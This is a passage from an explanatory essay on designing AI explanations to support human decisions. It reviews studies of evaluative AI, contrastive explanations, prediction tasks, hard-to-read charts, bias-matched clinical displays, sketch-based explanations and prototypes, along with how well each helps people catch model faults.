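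To test the approach, Le and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged whether a house would have a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they had to guess which price it supported. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction.

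Participants divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each seemed. The researchers scored these answers with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a person's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who puts 80 points on an answer scores 0.04 if it is right (a gap of 0.2) and 0.64 if it is wrong (a gap of 0.8).

The evaluative group made better decisions than either of the others. It over-relied less than the group that saw the prediction, but was slightly more likely to under-rely, or reject correct advice. It under-relied much less than the group that saw evidence without knowing what the evidence was for.

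These results support the display more than they support withholding the recommendation. The evaluative group saw evidence for three prices and the other groups saw evidence for only one, so the extra information may have produced the gain. Participants could also work out the recommendation by adding up the columns. Le and colleagues made the possible answers equally common in their data, and under that condition the answer with the highest total can serve as the model's prediction. Adding a fourth group that sees all the evidence and the prediction would test whether hiding the prediction matters.

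In their written reasons, members of the evaluative group relied more on the evidence shown and less on their own background knowledge than the other groups did. Miller, however, wanted to make better use of what people already know. If the evidence came from faulty data, such as the income data with the false ages, this group might be the least likely to notice.

The approach could also help with images, where a heatmap shows which region mattered but not why. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that gives evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, using concepts in the image instead of individual pixels. A dermatologist could then dispute a particular piece of evidence, which is hard to do with a heatmap.

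### What withholding an answer costs

One objection to these explanations is that people lose the benefit of good advice. If a model is right about 90 per cent of loans and an officer about 75 per cent, the officer would do better to copy the model than to weigh the evidence and improve to 85 per cent. The break-even calculation for cognitive forcing involves the same trade-off.

Experts may be especially likely to disregard good advice. Le and colleagues cite experiments in which radiologists who first judged X-rays on their own were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

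Miller replies that recommendations often fail to deliver their theoretical benefit because people ignore them or follow them blindly. He also limits the proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, have time to consider and are accountable for. It might apply to a bank considering an unusual mortgage, but would not apply to a lender with hundreds of small applications a day.

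High stakes also make a model's accuracy more valuable, however, so they don't settle whether to hide its answer. Miller's reply is strongest when the decision-maker, like the officer who knew about the promotion, has information that the model lacks. If the model has all the relevant information and uses it better than the decision-maker, hiding its answer is hard to justify.

People may also dislike the extra work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, cautions that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations. Miller reports that when he described the two friends to more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred Bluster, but it is easy to prefer Prudence when you don't have to do the extra work.

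The wider research gives designers little reason to assume that a new display will help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They classified the effect of the interventions tested as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about loan officers or doctors.

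### Answering the reader's likely objection

An explanation can also address the answer the reader probably has in mind. Psychologists have long argued that someone who asks "Why this?" usually means "Why this and not that?" In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system in which one model recommends an answer and another, trained on ordinary people's choices, predicts the alternative a person would most likely choose. The explanation covers only the points on which the two answers differ.

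In the loan example, suppose most officers would see the debts and expect a default, but the model predicts late payment. Subtracting the default column from the late-payment column gives about −0.5 for debts, +1.1 for income and −0.5 for the new job. The explanation might then be, "Many people would expect a default because of the debts and the new job, but the good income counts more strongly against it." An officer who had underestimated the income would learn of that mistake without having to find it in a list.

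Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The system's explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it suited her fitness and that she could do it indoors in a group.

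Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. Some participants saw the AI's answer contrasted with the one a person would likely give, and others saw it contrasted with a random answer. Another group answered first and then saw the AI's answer contrasted with their own.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrast with likely answer | Contrast with random answer | Contrast with own answer |
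|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the final five questions | 32% | 39% | 47% | 41% | 43% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 58% | 58% | 54% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with the likely answer learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. This matters because, according to Buçinca and colleagues, Gajos and Mamykina had earlier found that AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own skill, even when the explanations contained useful facts. But the gain was only 8 percentage points, or about 0.4 of a question, and people were tested immediately afterwards.

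It's less clear whether the benefit came from predicting the human answer. The difference between the likely and random contrasts was not statistically significant. A random exercise usually met some of the character's needs, so it may also have been a reasonable alternative. The comparison with people who had no AI also somewhat favours the AI groups, because the researchers screened only those groups, removing participants who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise.

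While the AI was available, the contrast made no significant difference to accuracy (56 per cent, against 58 with ordinary explanations). Across all the AI groups, people were right 56 per cent of the time overall but only 14 per cent when the AI was wrong, which implies about 73 per cent when the AI was right. People without AI got about 30 per cent right in both cases.

The contrasts did not reduce overreliance, but the experiment's design made a reduction unlikely. When the AI was wrong, the likely human answer was also wrong, and usually worse, so people who carefully compared the two would still have chosen the AI's. The result also fits Miller's view that a contrastive explanation is another form of Bluster, since it uses the alternative to argue for the AI's answer. A fact-checking language model can instead give reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. Buçinca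 and colleagues cite a study in which this reduced overreliance on wrong verdicts.

Answering first gave no protection either, although it had been one of the successful forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is unusually persuasive. People who gave an answer and then saw the AI's criticism of it also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the likely contrast from the start. Designers who can predict a common mistake may therefore do better to mention it before anyone makes it.

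### Predicting the model or explaining it back

A more demanding design has the reader predict the model's output before seeing it. The loan officer would see the applicant's details, along with charts for a few earlier cases, and guess what the model will recommend. An officer who expects approval and then sees a 30 per cent risk of default has a specific reason to look for what they missed.

The task can also reveal interactions between factors that a chart leaves out. An officer who has seen the original chart might be asked to predict the risk if the applicant had no debts. Subtracting the 14-point bar for debts gives 16 per cent. But if debts raise the model's risk estimate more for people in new jobs, clearing them also removes part of the risk attributed to the job, and the model's actual figure might be 12. An officer who gets this wrong learns that the bars can't always be subtracted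 separately.

Researchers have mostly used such questions to measure understanding, so there is little evidence about whether they help people. In Chromik and colleagues' lending study, doing badly on the questions made people less sure of their understanding, but the researchers did not test whether people then made better lending decisions.

Explaining the model back may be easier to do without thinking. Asked why the model recommended refusal, the officer can simply copy the chart by writing "large debts and a new job". Written exercises did little for people working alone in Chromik and colleagues' study, or for the chatbot users whom Poonsiriwong and colleagues warned.

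A specific prompt may work better than an empty box. MIT Media Lab describes the questions in Danry and colleagues' experiment as "AI-supported self-explanations", because people knew where to look but had to complete the reasoning themselves. In the loan example, the officer could be asked why the debts should outweigh the income, a question they can't answer by reading off the two longest bars.

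Both tasks direct attention to the model, which may not be what the decision requires. An officer could learn to predict a faulty model's outputs perfectly and then refuse the same people it does. Prediction seems better suited to data scientists inspecting a model before release. Someone who predicted that people aged 38 would earn about as much as people aged 37, and then saw the spike in the income model, would have a good reason to ask where it came from.

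## Charts redesigned for slow or for fast reading

Besides giving people an extra task, such as predicting a model's output, a designer can change the chart itself. Some researchers want charts that are harder to take in, so that people have to think about them, while others want charts that people can read correctly at a glance.

### Making a chart harder to read

Most advice on chart design favours speed. Edward Tufte, for example, recommends using as much of the ink as possible for data. Hullman, Adar and Shah (2011) argue in *Benefitting InfoVis with Visual Difficulties* that people may understand efficient charts only superficially, and that designers should sometimes add obstacles. People answer questions about a line graph faster when each line has its own label, but in earlier research by Shah, people who had to match the lines to a separate legend remembered the data better and described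 it more thoughtfully.

Hullman and colleagues also discuss a study in which people remembered heavily illustrated charts better than plain ones several weeks later. They caution that the illustrations may have helped because they were novel, or because they repeated the message, as with a monster surrounding a chart of "monstrous costs". The charts had only about five values each, far fewer than many model explanations have.

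These studies measured how well people understood and remembered a chart, which is a different task from finding a model's faults. For example, a data scientist could remember the income model's spike at age 38 for weeks without asking where it came from.

Hullman and colleagues also suggest hard-to-read type for labels on charts used in crucial decisions, such as those about health or college. If people take ease as a sign that something is true, difficulty might prompt them to think again. In 2007, the psychologist Adam Alter and colleagues reported evidence for this from 40 people who solved puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. According to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 90 per cent of those who read the puzzles in normal type made at least one mistake, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in barely legible type.

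Later studies did not reproduce the result. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved. The pooled data covered 7,365 people, according to the blog post *The study that just won’t die*. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among people of higher ability or in the particular settings they examined. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether poor number skills could have hidden the effect, but hard-to-read type did not help people at any level of numeracy.

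The hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but didn't improve their reasoning. De Neys's theory would predict this because hard-to-read type doesn't give a reader a competing intuition. The cost-benefit account would predict it too, because the type makes checking more work without making a mistake easier to catch.

Some charts are harder to read because they contain more information, and the replications don't rule out using them. The one-input plot for age takes longer to read than a ranking of inputs, but it shows the spike at 38, which the ranking can't. A reader who deciphers a blurred ranking learns only what the clear version would have shown. Hullman and colleagues similarly recommend a complex display when it represents a relationship more accurately, and they recommend pairing it with a prediction task so that people engage with it.

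Legends are a less clear case. They contain the same information as direct labels but can make decisions less accurate, according to other research that Hullman and colleagues cite. Having people draw part of a chart may be more promising. In one study, people who marked the size of a risk on a bar chart themselves later judged it more accurately.

### Giving readers what they need to check

Many readers can't check a chart even if they want to, because it leaves out information they need. Very few people in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey could accurately say what the score axis measured, so the most basic fix is to name the units.

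A score of 0.7 doubles the odds of a high income. Most people would find this easier to understand as a change in probability, but the size of that change depends on the person's starting chance and the order in which the inputs are counted. If someone starts with a 25 per cent chance and has two inputs that each score 0.7, the first raises the chance to 40 per cent and the second raises it to 57 per cent. Whichever input is counted first adds 15 percentage points, and the other adds 17. SHAP averages over both orders, which gives each bar 16 points. The designer can either print those 16 points, which apply only to this person, or write "doubles the odds", which is true for everyone but harder to understand.

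Matching scales matter when people compare charts. If the scores for age range from −1.5 to 1.5 and a second input's scores range from −0.05 to 0.05, software that stretches both plots to the same height makes the second input's small variation look as important as age's. Heatmaps have the same problem. In the husky example, the hottest cell was 3.0 for "husky" and 2.4 for "wolf", but the two look equally bright when software scales the maps separately. On a shared scale, the wolf cell would be a fifth fainter.

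Data counts can reveal faults directly. A strip of bars under the plot for age would show about twice as many people aged 38 as 37 or 39. The pneumonia dataset listed missing heart rates as zero, so the strip under the heart rate plot would have a huge bar at zero and a gap across the normal range, and a doctor could see that something was wrong without understanding the model.

Error bars can instead make a false value look well supported. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, the fault left 33 high earners among the 50 people aged 38, a share with a 95 per cent interval of 53 to 79 per cent. If age 37 has 25 people and 8 high earners, its interval runs from about 14 to 50 per cent. The spike at 38 looks well supported because its interval is narrower and the two don't overlap. Error bars show how much a result could vary by chance, assuming that every recorded age is correct.

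### Matching displays to biases

Designers could also start from the mistakes people are likely to make. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, took four biases from research on intensive care and proposed displays to counter each one:

| Bias | How a doctor goes wrong | Proposed display |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Notices that a patient resembles one condition and misses a closer match | Typical patients for each diagnosis, and how similar this patient is to them |
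| Availability | Thinks a memorable condition is more common than it is | How common each diagnosis is |
| Anchoring | Settles on an early idea | Evidence for several diagnoses, and changes to the inputs that would alter the prediction |
| Confirmation | Looks only for support for a suspected diagnosis | The patient's findings before the predicted diagnosis, and how common each diagnosis is |

In *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, a short guide to the approach, developers first study their users' goals and biases. They then choose explanations that support good reasoning or counter those biases, and combine these explanations in one interface.

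The steps are easiest to follow for confirmation bias. Experienced doctors tend to reason from findings to a diagnosis, while novices often start with a suspected diagnosis and look for findings that fit. Most AI tools show the prediction and its confidence first, which gives a novice a diagnosis to confirm. Wang and colleagues would show the findings first. If the AI predicts that a patient is in shock, the doctor sees that low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure stand out, and thinks about what could cause them before seeing the prediction.

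Next, the doctor sees how common each possible diagnosis is. If heart failure is four times as common as shock in that unit, the findings must be more than four times as common in patients with shock as in patients with heart failure before shock becomes the more likely diagnosis. (Wang and colleagues point out that a SHAP chart already includes the model's overall rate as its base value.) The doctor sees the AI's prediction last.

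If a feature-importance chart presents the findings before the diagnosis, its bars mean little to the doctor, because they measure how much each finding counts towards a particular diagnosis. Le and colleagues' house-price experiments suggest that this is a real handicap. Showing evidence for several diagnoses side by side, as Wang and colleagues suggest to reduce anchoring, would solve the problem but give the doctor much more to read.

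Wang and colleagues built a working tool from real intensive care records. The model used 833 inputs, which they grouped into 17 vital signs for display. They tried it with 14 clinicians, who had worked for 2.9 years on average and each spent about half an hour diagnosing one or two patients. Mistaken predictions and explanations were outside the scope of this first study, so it can't show whether the displays prevent errors. The tool also takes its figures for how common each diagnosis is from the training data, so any fault in the data could affect them too.

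### How well quick reading works

Slow reading can fail in its own ways. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programs that simulate how people might estimate the average height of two bars. No people took part. The slow program reads each bar against the axis, holds both values in memory and averages them. The fast program visually estimates the midpoint between the tops of the bars and reads only that value. At each step, both programs calculate whether another look at the chart would reduce uncertainty enough to be worthwhile.

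The fast program was right 92 per cent of the time and the slow one 98 per cent, across all combinations of heights from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The gap partly reflects the assumptions, because Goldwyn and colleagues gave the fast program less time and added random error to its first look but not to the slow program's.

The programs also failed under different conditions. When the researchers made memories fade quickly, the slow program's accuracy fell sharply because it had to remember two values. When they biased readings towards the numbered marks on the axis, the fast program lost accuracy sooner. If people behave similarly, a chart for slow reading should display intermediate results so that readers don't have to remember them. The pay chart, for instance, could print running totals of 50, 62, 54 and 59.

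In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) asked 222 participants for their beliefs about 24 relationships, such as whether people who spend more time on social media sleep less. For each one, participants then saw a chart of 7, 15 or 30 data points and could revise their answer. The researchers compared these answers with the results of two statistical programs given the same data, one starting from the participant's belief and the other from no prior belief.

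The data came from a known relationship plus random noise, so some samples were misleading. The table shows the researchers' estimates of who came closer to the truth, depending on how far the correlation in the sample was from its expected value:

| Gap in correlation | Samples with at least this gap | People compared with program using their belief | People compared with program using no belief |
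|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 2.1 times further from the truth | 3.8 times further |
| 0.2 | 41% | About equal | 3.0 times closer |
| 0.4 | 14% | 1.7 times closer | 4.0 times closer |

People did worse than the programs on representative samples but better on very misleading ones, apparently because they distrusted charts that contradicted what they already believed. They were also more overconfident than either program.

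Quick distrust looked useful in this experiment, whose design favoured it. Koonchanok and colleagues had set the "true" relationships by averaging the beliefs of 61 online workers, so participants who stuck to common opinion were likely to be right. In a field where common opinion is wrong, the same habit would make people reject good evidence.

### Sketches and typical examples

If people are going to read quickly anyway, designers could make explanations that suit quick reading. Zhang and colleagues took this approach in June 2026 with SketchXplain, which explains an image model's prediction with a simple line drawing. For facial expressions, the model first identifies muscle movements, such as a raised eyebrow or a dropped jaw, and then predicts the expression from them. The software finds where each movement appears in the photo and picks out the relevant lines. It then draws 24 curved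 strokes and adjusts them to minimize

$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - 0.1\,\cos(z_s, z_y) + 0.01\,\kappa$$

Here $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ are numerical summaries of the sketch, the photo and the predicted label, which come from another AI model trained to match pictures with words. Each cosine is larger when the two summaries it compares are more alike, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The result is a smooth sketch that resembles both the photo and the prediction.

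Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could read the sketches at a glance by showing 176 participants 72 images for 33 to 167 milliseconds each. The images included sketches, plain outlines, heatmaps and the original photos. After each image, participants chose from six expressions and selected the muscle movements they had noticed.

At the shortest viewing time, people matched the AI's label more often with sketches or outlines than with the photos themselves. With slightly more time, they recalled more of the relevant muscle movements from sketches than from any other explanation. Heatmaps did worst, but most of the comparison showed them on a blank background, whereas people normally see them over a photo. When the researchers kept the highlighted parts of the photo visible, people did better than with heatmaps alone but still recalled fewer movements than with sketches.

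The test measured whether people saw the expression the AI had predicted, so on any image the AI got wrong, a participant who recognized the real expression would have lost marks. The method may also make mistakes more convincing, because the middle term in the formula rewards strokes that resemble the predicted label. If the AI mistakes a sad face for an angry one, the sketch may look angrier than the photo. This effect may be small, since the term has a tenth of the weight given to resembling the photo, and the software drops it for the last 30 per cent of the adjustments.

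Quick reading also depends on what people already know. When ten people without medical training used sketches to judge skin lesions, they reasoned more deliberately than people had when judging faces, and one said the lines took time to understand. Zhang and colleagues did not test speed on lesions, because people would have needed substantial training first.

For tables of data, Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend prototypes, or typical examples. A loan officer might compare the current applicant with a typical borrower who defaulted, shown alongside. A prototype can also be a small group of facts that belong together, such as an income between $15,000 and $25,000 with debts above $5,000, which the officer could think of as "financial instability". They argue that people naturally sort things by comparing them with typical cases, and can take in one familiar pattern more easily than dozens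 of separate bars.

Most of the evidence for this comes from data other than tables. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a study of images, text and audio in which people preferred examples to feature-importance explanations and understood them better. They acknowledge that the claimed benefits remain "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings", and that nobody has yet found a generally successful way to extract such groups of facts from tables.

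Typical examples could also encourage people to judge by resemblance alone, as they do in Kahneman's question about Steve. Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers default, and the "financial instability" pattern fits 80 of the 200 defaulters and 120 of the 800 who repay. Defaulters are nearly three times as likely to fit the pattern (40 against 15 per cent), but most people who fit it still repay. Wang and colleagues' advice to show how common each outcome is would help here, because the officer could see "80 of the 200 people who fit this pattern defaulted" beside the example.

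### Could a quick reader find a fault?

An intuitive explanation can expose a fault in a model that conflicts with common sense. Karolczak and Stefanowski imagine a model that predicts financial risk from whether an applicant's ID number falls in a certain range and the application was made after noon. Anyone who saw that combination presented as a typical risky case would know at once that the model had learned something meaningless. They think this kind of mismatch would work like cognitive forcing and make people switch to slow thinking.

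The false ages in the income data would be much harder to catch this way. A typical high earner in that dataset might be 38, with a degree and a full-time job. The one-input plot at least shows a spike, but the typical example would hide the fault, because 38 is both the average age and an ordinary one for someone with a good income.

Another reason sketches may hide faults is that Zhang and colleagues train their system to avoid highlighting areas far from where each facial movement should appear, so that the explanations look sensible. They also describe the drawing stage as a rationalization that goes beyond the original model. A sensible sketch, like a sensible heatmap, is therefore weak evidence that the model works sensibly. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could use the sketches to find the AI's mistakes, and suggest this for future research.

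Karolczak and Stefanowski propose measuring "constructive distrust", meaning whether an explanation makes people think harder when the model is wrong. An experimenter could take a sound model and a faulty one with equally good test scores, and explain both to people with sketches, typical examples or feature-importance charts. Some people would see each explanation for two seconds and others for as long as they liked. Everyone would then decide whether to approve each model and say what, if anything, was wrong with it.

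The experimenter would have to count sound models wrongly rejected as well as faulty ones caught. Suppose people shown typical examples rejected 80 per cent of faulty models and 60 per cent of sound ones, while people shown feature-importance charts rejected 50 and 10 per cent. Those shown examples would have caught more faulty models, but mostly because they were more suspicious of all the models. The charts would have helped people more in telling faulty models from sound ones, since the gap between the two rejection rates was 40 percentage points with charts and 20 with examples.

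The faults would also need to vary. An ID number used to predict risk would test whether people notice an absurd fault, and the false ages would test whether they notice one that looks normal. For images, the experimenter could add sketches of wrong predictions and see whether people who look at them longer become more likely to reject the AI's answer or only more certain that it is right.
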